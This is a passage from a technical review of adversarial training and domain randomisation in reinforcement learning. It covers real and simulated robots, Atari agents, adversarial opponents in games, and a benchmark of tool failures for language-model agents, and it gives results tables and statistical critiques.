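A year before RARL, *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) trained an adversary on a real two-armed robot. The agent looked at an object and chose where and at what angle to grip it. The adversary then chose one of 15 ways to shake the gripper. In a later stage, the adversary tried to snatch the object with the other arm, choosing from 36 grips.

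A failed grasp scored 0. A successful one scored

1 − α · (adversary's estimated chance of breaking the grasp)

where α sets how much the adversary matters. With α = 1, a grasp that the best shake would break 70% of the time scores 0.3, and one that it would break 10% of the time scores 0.9. Without the adversary, both would count as equally good.

The researchers tested the policies on ten new objects, with ten attempts each, without an adversary. Training used a weak grip of 7 newtons. For the second row of results, they raised the force to the maximum of 35 newtons, put rubber on the robot's fingers and let the program consider ten times as many grasp points.

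| Test | No adversary | Shaking adversary | Shaking, then snatching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grip | 47% | 58% | 65% |
| Strong grip | 68% | 80% | 82% |

More practice can't explain the gain, because the policy without an adversary had learned from 56,000 attempts and the final adversarial policy from about 51,000. Chance could explain the gain with the strong grip. Attempts on the same object are not independent, so comparing objects is safer. The final policy did better on five objects, the same on four and worse on one, a hand tool, where successes fell from ten to six. A paired t-test across the ten objects gives a p-value of about 0.14 for the strong grip and about 0.02 for the weak grip.

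The robustness carried over to objects that the robot had never handled, but the experiment didn't test transfer from simulation to reality, because all the adversarial training took place on the real robot. The researchers also didn't compare adversarial training with domain randomisation or random shakes. Any shake reveals whether a grasp is firm, so random ones might have helped nearly as much.

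### Finding and repairing a walking robot's weaknesses

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They began with a simple simulated policy that had not trained with random pushes. Four standard tests with random pushes never made it fall in 1,000 trials, while a learned adversary with the same force limit made it fall every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to make it fall, and three succeeded.

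The next attack was on a much stronger policy, which had trained with domain randomisation and had controlled a robot in an underground robotics competition. The adversary could change the speed commands and falsify the robot's estimate of its tilt. The robot stayed upright in simulation and on hardware when the tilt errors were at most 2 degrees, but lost its balance in both at 3 degrees. Errors of almost 3 degrees occur in ordinary use, even on a flat indoor floor. This is good evidence that an adversary can find real weaknesses that random testing misses.

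To repair the policy, the researchers continued its training in simulation. The robot faced the learned adversary with a probability of 5% and random disturbances otherwise. The adversary could now also push on the robot's feet. The researchers kept the adversary's share low so that the robot wouldn't become too cautious. Newly trained adversaries then failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to 5 degrees, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before.

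In the most relevant tests, which involved no adversary, the retrained policy kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, while the original policy quickly fell off balance. Shi and colleagues show these tests as snapshots and don't give success rates. The original policy serves as a control because it was trained with domain randomisation alone, but the retrained policy had also had more training. A fairer control would have had the same amount of extra training, with random disturbances instead of an adversary.

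A smaller simulated experiment shows that such a repair can be narrow. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could push the robot sideways in only one direction, then retrained the robot against it. A new adversary that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the other side.

### The closest comparison so far

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk over rough ground using a laser scanner. Their adversary could falsify the robot's sensor readings and its map of the ground, and change its actions and motor strength. The domain randomisation control varied the same quantities within the same limits.

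The adversary also decided when to attack, and paid for each attack:

adversary's objective = reward for making the robot unstable − λ · number of steps attacked

With a suitable λ, the adversary did not disturb the robot on flat ground but attacked as it stepped onto stairs. Constant attacks made policies overcautious, and in simulation without disturbances these policies could do worse than those trained with domain randomisation. If λ was too high, the adversary attacked so rarely that the robot learned little.

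On the real robot, the researchers made 20 attempts per terrain with each policy:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.03 for slopes and 0.02 for stairs. The differences on gravel, sand and grass could each be due to chance, although the same policy did better on all three. The randomised policy often tripped over thin ridges where two terrains met, which the scanner's map didn't show. The adversarial policy handled them better, perhaps because its adversary had falsified the map during training just when an error mattered most.

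Zhang and colleagues also had the robot imitate a 48-second dance. The policy trained with randomisation lost its balance after 26 seconds, but the policy trained against an adversary finished the dance.

The adversarial policy's advantage had been much smaller in simulation under random disturbances, where it succeeded in 97.4% of attempts and the randomised policy in 94.4%. Under attack, the adversarial policy still succeeded in 95.7% of attempts, but the randomised policy's success rate fell to 0%. The randomised policy therefore had a weakness that testing with random disturbances had not detected, and it also did worse on real stairs.

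But some of the improvement may have come from extra training rather than from the adversary. Adversarial training started from a policy that had already learned to walk, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe equivalent extra training for the randomised policy. They also present the results as a comparison of two policies, so the 20 attempts don't show how much results vary between training runs.

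### The missing experiment

None of these hardware studies isolates the effect of a learned adversary. To do so, researchers could take one policy trained with domain randomisation and continue its training in four ways, with the same number of learning steps for the agent:

- domain randomisation alone;
- domain randomisation with random pushes and sensor errors;
- domain randomisation with disturbances from untrained networks;
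- domain randomisation with an adversary that keeps learning.

The last three should disturb the robot equally often and have the same limits on strength. If the adversary still did better, it would have to be because it chose better disturbances or better moments to apply them.

Each version would need several independent training runs from different initial policies. The researchers should then test all the policies in random order on changes that none of them had trained on, such as a heavy backpack, worn feet or a wet floor. Ideally, the operator wouldn't know which policy is running.

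Tests on physical robots would also need more attempts. If the true success rates were 70% and 90%, a test with 20 attempts per method would detect the difference only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 62 attempts per method, and more if success varied much between training runs.

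## Changes in images, opponents and tools

An agent that plays a video game may receive a darker image, an agent in a contest may meet an opponent that moves strangely, and a language model may call a software tool that returns an error. Experiments in these settings help show whether robustness to one kind of disturbance carries over to another.

### False observations

An attacker can alter the images an agent sees without training a second learner. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the agent's network to calculate how to change each pixel so that the agent's preferred action looks worse, then changes the pixels slightly in that direction. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games, and found that agents trained with each algorithm were vulnerable.

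Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, retrained Pong-playing agents on either images altered by an adversarial attack or images with random noise. Both kinds of retraining made the agents more resistant to the attack, although the adversarial images may have worked better. These preliminary results suggest that training with random disturbances can also help against an adversary.

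A gradient-based attack treats each image separately, so it can miss dangers that build up over many steps. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. In fog, the wide bridge may be the better choice. Training the agent to act almost the same way when observations are almost the same protects it against many small errors. But to choose the wide bridge, the agent has to learn that small errors on the narrow one can end in a fall, and this training doesn't teach it that.

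ATLA, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an agent against a learned adversary. The two take turns learning, as in RARL, but ATLA's adversary falsifies the agent's observations within a fixed limit. Training both takes about twice as many simulation steps. The adversary also has to learn from episodes with the current agent, which makes it hard to use algorithms such as SAC that reuse old experience.

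Nakanishi and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called VALT, which has an adversary but doesn't train it separately. Instead, the program uses the agent's critic to work out how much harm a false observation would do:

adversary's value for õ in state s = −(average of Q(s, a) over the actions a that the agent takes when it sees õ)

Here õ is the false observation and Q is the critic's estimate. Suppose a car should brake, and the critic's estimate is 90 for braking and 40 for accelerating. An accurate observation is worth −90 to the adversary, and a false one that makes the car accelerate is worth −40, so the adversary favors the false one. The critic's estimates must account for the same adversary interfering at later steps. A penalty also limits how far the adversary can depart from choosing evenly among the permitted observations. Nakanishi and colleagues treat false observations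 and changed physics as separate problems and don't compare VALT with methods such as RARL.

In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, agents trained against one adversary did badly against others, and ATLA's agents have a similar weakness. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested six defences on three simulated robots. Each agent faced 2,328 learned attackers, which differed in type, training settings and random seed. The table shows the returns for ATLA and for SA-Reg, a method that only penalises the agent for reacting differently to similar observations.

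| Robot | ATLA, no attack | ATLA, worst attacker | SA-Reg, no attack | SA-Reg, worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5401 | 343 | 4903 | 3796 |
| Hopper | 3261 | 869 | 3555 | 1129 |
| Walker2d | 6132 | 222 | 6129 | 401 |

On HalfCheetah, the simple penalty protected the agent far better than a learned adversary. The difference on Walker2d means little, because returns varied by almost 2,000 in either direction. A variant of ATLA with a more efficient adversary did better on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but lost more than half its return on every robot.

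ATLA may do better in normal use, because Andam and colleagues trained every method for two million steps, while the ATLA agents in RobustRLlib had about five million. Andam and colleagues also left out the smoothness penalty that earlier researchers had combined with ATLA. Still, their experiment shows that a test with few attackers can easily mislead, because the settings that produced the strongest attackers against one defence rarely did so against another. Earlier studies typically used only 30 to 200 attackers.

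### Darker, blurred and shifted images

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested whether robustness to tiny changes in pixels carries over to more natural changes in an image. The experiments compared ordinary Atari agents with agents trained by two methods, SA-DDQN and RADIAL. For each training image, SA-DDQN calculates

the maximum, over permitted images s′, of [ highest value of any other action in s′ − value of the preferred action in s′ ]

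where the preferred action is the agent's choice in the original image. If this number is high, a permitted change could make the agent switch actions, so SA-DDQN adds a penalty. RADIAL calculates upper and lower bounds on the value of each action and penalises overlaps that could lead to a worse choice. Both methods use the agent's current network, so the worst case changes as the agent learns. But neither trains an adversary, and neither looks for a sequence of false images that would do harm later.

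The table shows how much of its score each agent lost. A loss of 100% means the agent fell to the lowest possible score.

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97.1% | 88.1% | 95.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 98.4% | 96.0% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
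| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Blur | 98.3% | 0.3% | 98.5% | 100% | 80.5% | 90.1% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Shift | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Some of these changes were very small, such as rotating the BankHeist image by 1.4 degrees or moving it by one pixel in each direction. Robustness to altered pixels gave almost no protection, except against blur.

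Korkmaz goes further and concludes that adversarially trained agents are less robust than ordinary ones. The evidence comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. When the brightness increased by between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent lost nearly all of its score and the ordinary agent lost almost none. The paper reports these results mostly as plots. The table can't support the conclusion because the changes it covers were strong enough to eliminate nearly all of the ordinary agents' scores, so the adversarially trained agents could hardly do worse.

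The limits used in training explain why the protection ended so soon. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, SA-DDQN is trained to resist changes of at most 1 in any pixel. A brightness increase of 1 across the whole image is within that limit, but an increase of 3.1 is not. Moving the image by one pixel far exceeds the limit, even though a person would hardly notice, because some pixels at the edge of a white object on a black background change by 255.

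This doesn't explain why the trained agent did worse than an ordinary one. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, had found a possible reason by calculating the smallest change to an image that would make an agent switch actions. For ordinary agents, these changes contained more fine detail, like static, while for agents trained with SA-DDQN they varied more gradually across the image. Adversarial training seems to have made the agents less sensitive to fine patterns and more sensitive to broad ones. Some of the changes were even within the limit that the training was supposed to cover.

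This fits the results for brightness, which is a broad change, and for blur, which removes fine detail. It fits the other results less well. Compression artefacts also affect fine detail, but overall the adversarially trained agents performed no better on images with them than ordinary agents, and RADIAL's agent failed on blurred images in BankHeist.

Adversarial training in the 2021 study removed some weaknesses but also created new ones. The study measured how much each pixel mattered to each agent by setting pixels to zero one at a time and recording how much the estimated value of the agent's choice fell. The ordinary Pong agent's sensitivity was as spread out as if about 2,500 pixels mattered equally, compared with about four for the adversarially trained agent. In BankHeist, the equivalent number fell from about 1,500 to 24.

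According to Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2023 results demonstrate that certified adversarial training limits an agent's ability to generalise. The brightness results support this, but the blur results contradict it. Neither method uses a learned adversary, so the results also don't show how an agent trained with ATLA would perform on darker images.

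### Opponents that fall over

Two-player games let researchers separate unusual conditions from adversarial ones, because an opponent can behave strangely without exploiting the agent's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used games between simulated robots, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker, a robot takes a penalty kick against a goalkeeper, or two robots wrestle. The agents had learned by self-play, practising against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps. The researchers froze these agents and trained new adversaries against them for only 20 million steps.

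The agents also faced two untrained opponents, one that moved at random and one that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of games as a wrestler or blocker, so the agents could handle unfamiliar opponents in those games. In the penalty game, however, these opponents won 30% to 50% of the time.

The trained adversary won 86% of games as a blocker, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, yet the runner usually fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary. Hiding the position made the runner do worse against a normal blocker.

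Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain these defeats. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activity in the runner's network during games against a normal opponent. By that model's measure, the random opponent produced activity nearly as unusual as the adversary's, but the runner still beat it almost every time. As with Shi and colleagues' walking robot, a learned adversary revealed a weakness that random behaviour had not.

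Training the runner against the adversary fixed only part of the problem. The adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. When the researchers mixed both opponents in training, the normal blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48% before the retraining. A newly trained adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, though it had to use a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The retraining had therefore taught the runner to ignore confusing poses but not to avoid an obstacle.

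In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent against many opponents at once. Their method resembles RAP, but each opponent trains for as many steps as the agent, so adding opponents doesn't reduce how much each one trains. Training against 80 opponents therefore takes 81 times as many steps in total as the agent's own training.

In Laser Tag, a simple game in which two players try to hit each other with a light beam, agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat them. Training against populations of 20 to 80 opponents did not rule out such attacks. Finding a successful adversary generally took longer, though the results were noisy.

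Their other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, and only one player knows which is the target. The researchers found no successful adversary until they let the players send each other one of 50 messages that had no effect on the physics. An adversary that knew the target then earned almost twice the return of a normal opponent. Training against two opponents removed this advantage, and training against more brought no significant improvement.

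Both games measure protection against a new attacker, not robustness to ordinary changes, such as a slower opponent or a larger arena.

### Tools that fail

Some language models act as agents by calling software tools, for example to search a database or book a flight. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, compare the faults that such agents meet in use with the gap between a robot's simulator and the real world. Their benchmark starts with 199 requests and adds 22 types of fault, all based on reported software problems or published research. The faults fall into four groups:

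- noisy text, such as typing errors in the request or reworded tool descriptions;
- distractor tools, such as a second tool with the same name but the wrong inputs;
- misleading information about tools, such as a name that suggests a tool is cheap when its description gives a higher cost;
- failed calls, in which the first call returns an error, such as a timeout, and the model has to try again.

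Across 21 models, noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, misleading information by about 40 and failed calls by about 30. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one family, failed calls lowered accuracy by 29.6 points for the model with 8 billion parameters and by 39.6 points for the one with 32 billion.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for choosing the right tool and inputs. The new training set had about 4,000 examples, with faults drawn evenly from the first three groups. It contained no failed calls, so testing the model on them measured transfer to a new kind of fault. They compared this model with one trained the same way on clean examples. The two models were about equally accurate on clean requests (63.8% and 64.3%), and the table shows how many percentage points each lost with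 each kind of fault.

| Fault | Included in randomised training | Loss, clean training | Loss, randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy text | Yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Distractor tools | Yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Misleading information | Yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Failed calls | No | 31.5 | 23.1 |

The loss from failed calls shrank by 27%, although the model had never seen a failed call in training. The researchers suggest that it had become more persistent. After an error, the model trained on clean examples failed 808 times, making no new call in 380 of those cases and a wrong one in 428. The other model failed 702 times, making no new call in about 240 cases and a wrong one in about 462.

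Part of this benefit may come from avoiding damage caused by clean training. Failed calls lowered the model's accuracy by 23.7 points before either kind of training, about the same as after randomised training, and by 31.5 points after clean training. Accuracy with failed calls was 37% at the start, 32% after clean training and 41% after randomised training. The published margins of error cover only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

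A separate experiment measured how much training on one group of faults helped with another. The model trained on clean examples was right 18.8% of the time when given misleading information. Training with only noisy text and distractors raised this to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that also included misleading information raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other faults therefore gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading information.

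Zhou and colleagues used domain randomisation, although they call their training inputs "adversarial". Their program drew the types of fault at random and didn't adapt them to the model's mistakes. An adversary that picked the most damaging faults for the current model might improve transfer, or it might teach the model to handle only a few types of fault. Researchers could test this by training the same model with the same faults and letting an adversary choose among them.

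### The same response to a different change

Where robustness carried over, something the agent had already learned usually helped it handle the new change. The BankHeist agent seems to have relied less on fine detail, which would help with a blurred image. The language model had become more persistent, which helped when a call failed. The runner had learned to ignore an opponent's strange poses, but this did not keep it from tripping.

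Some results don't fit this pattern. ATLA trains agents only on false observations, but in RobustRLlib the group of methods that includes it also beat their base algorithms across a mixture of shifts, including changed physics. Memory may account for some of that gain, since Schott and colleagues note that it helps against both false observations and changed physics. Training has also failed on tests that resembled it. New attackers on observations defeated ATLA's agents, and practice with distractor tools didn't help the language model handle them in testing.

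Transfer is also easier to explain after an experiment than to predict. Zhou and colleagues expected their training to help with the three kinds of fault it included, but not with failed calls. It did help with failed calls, and it did not help with distractor tools, which were one of the three included faults.
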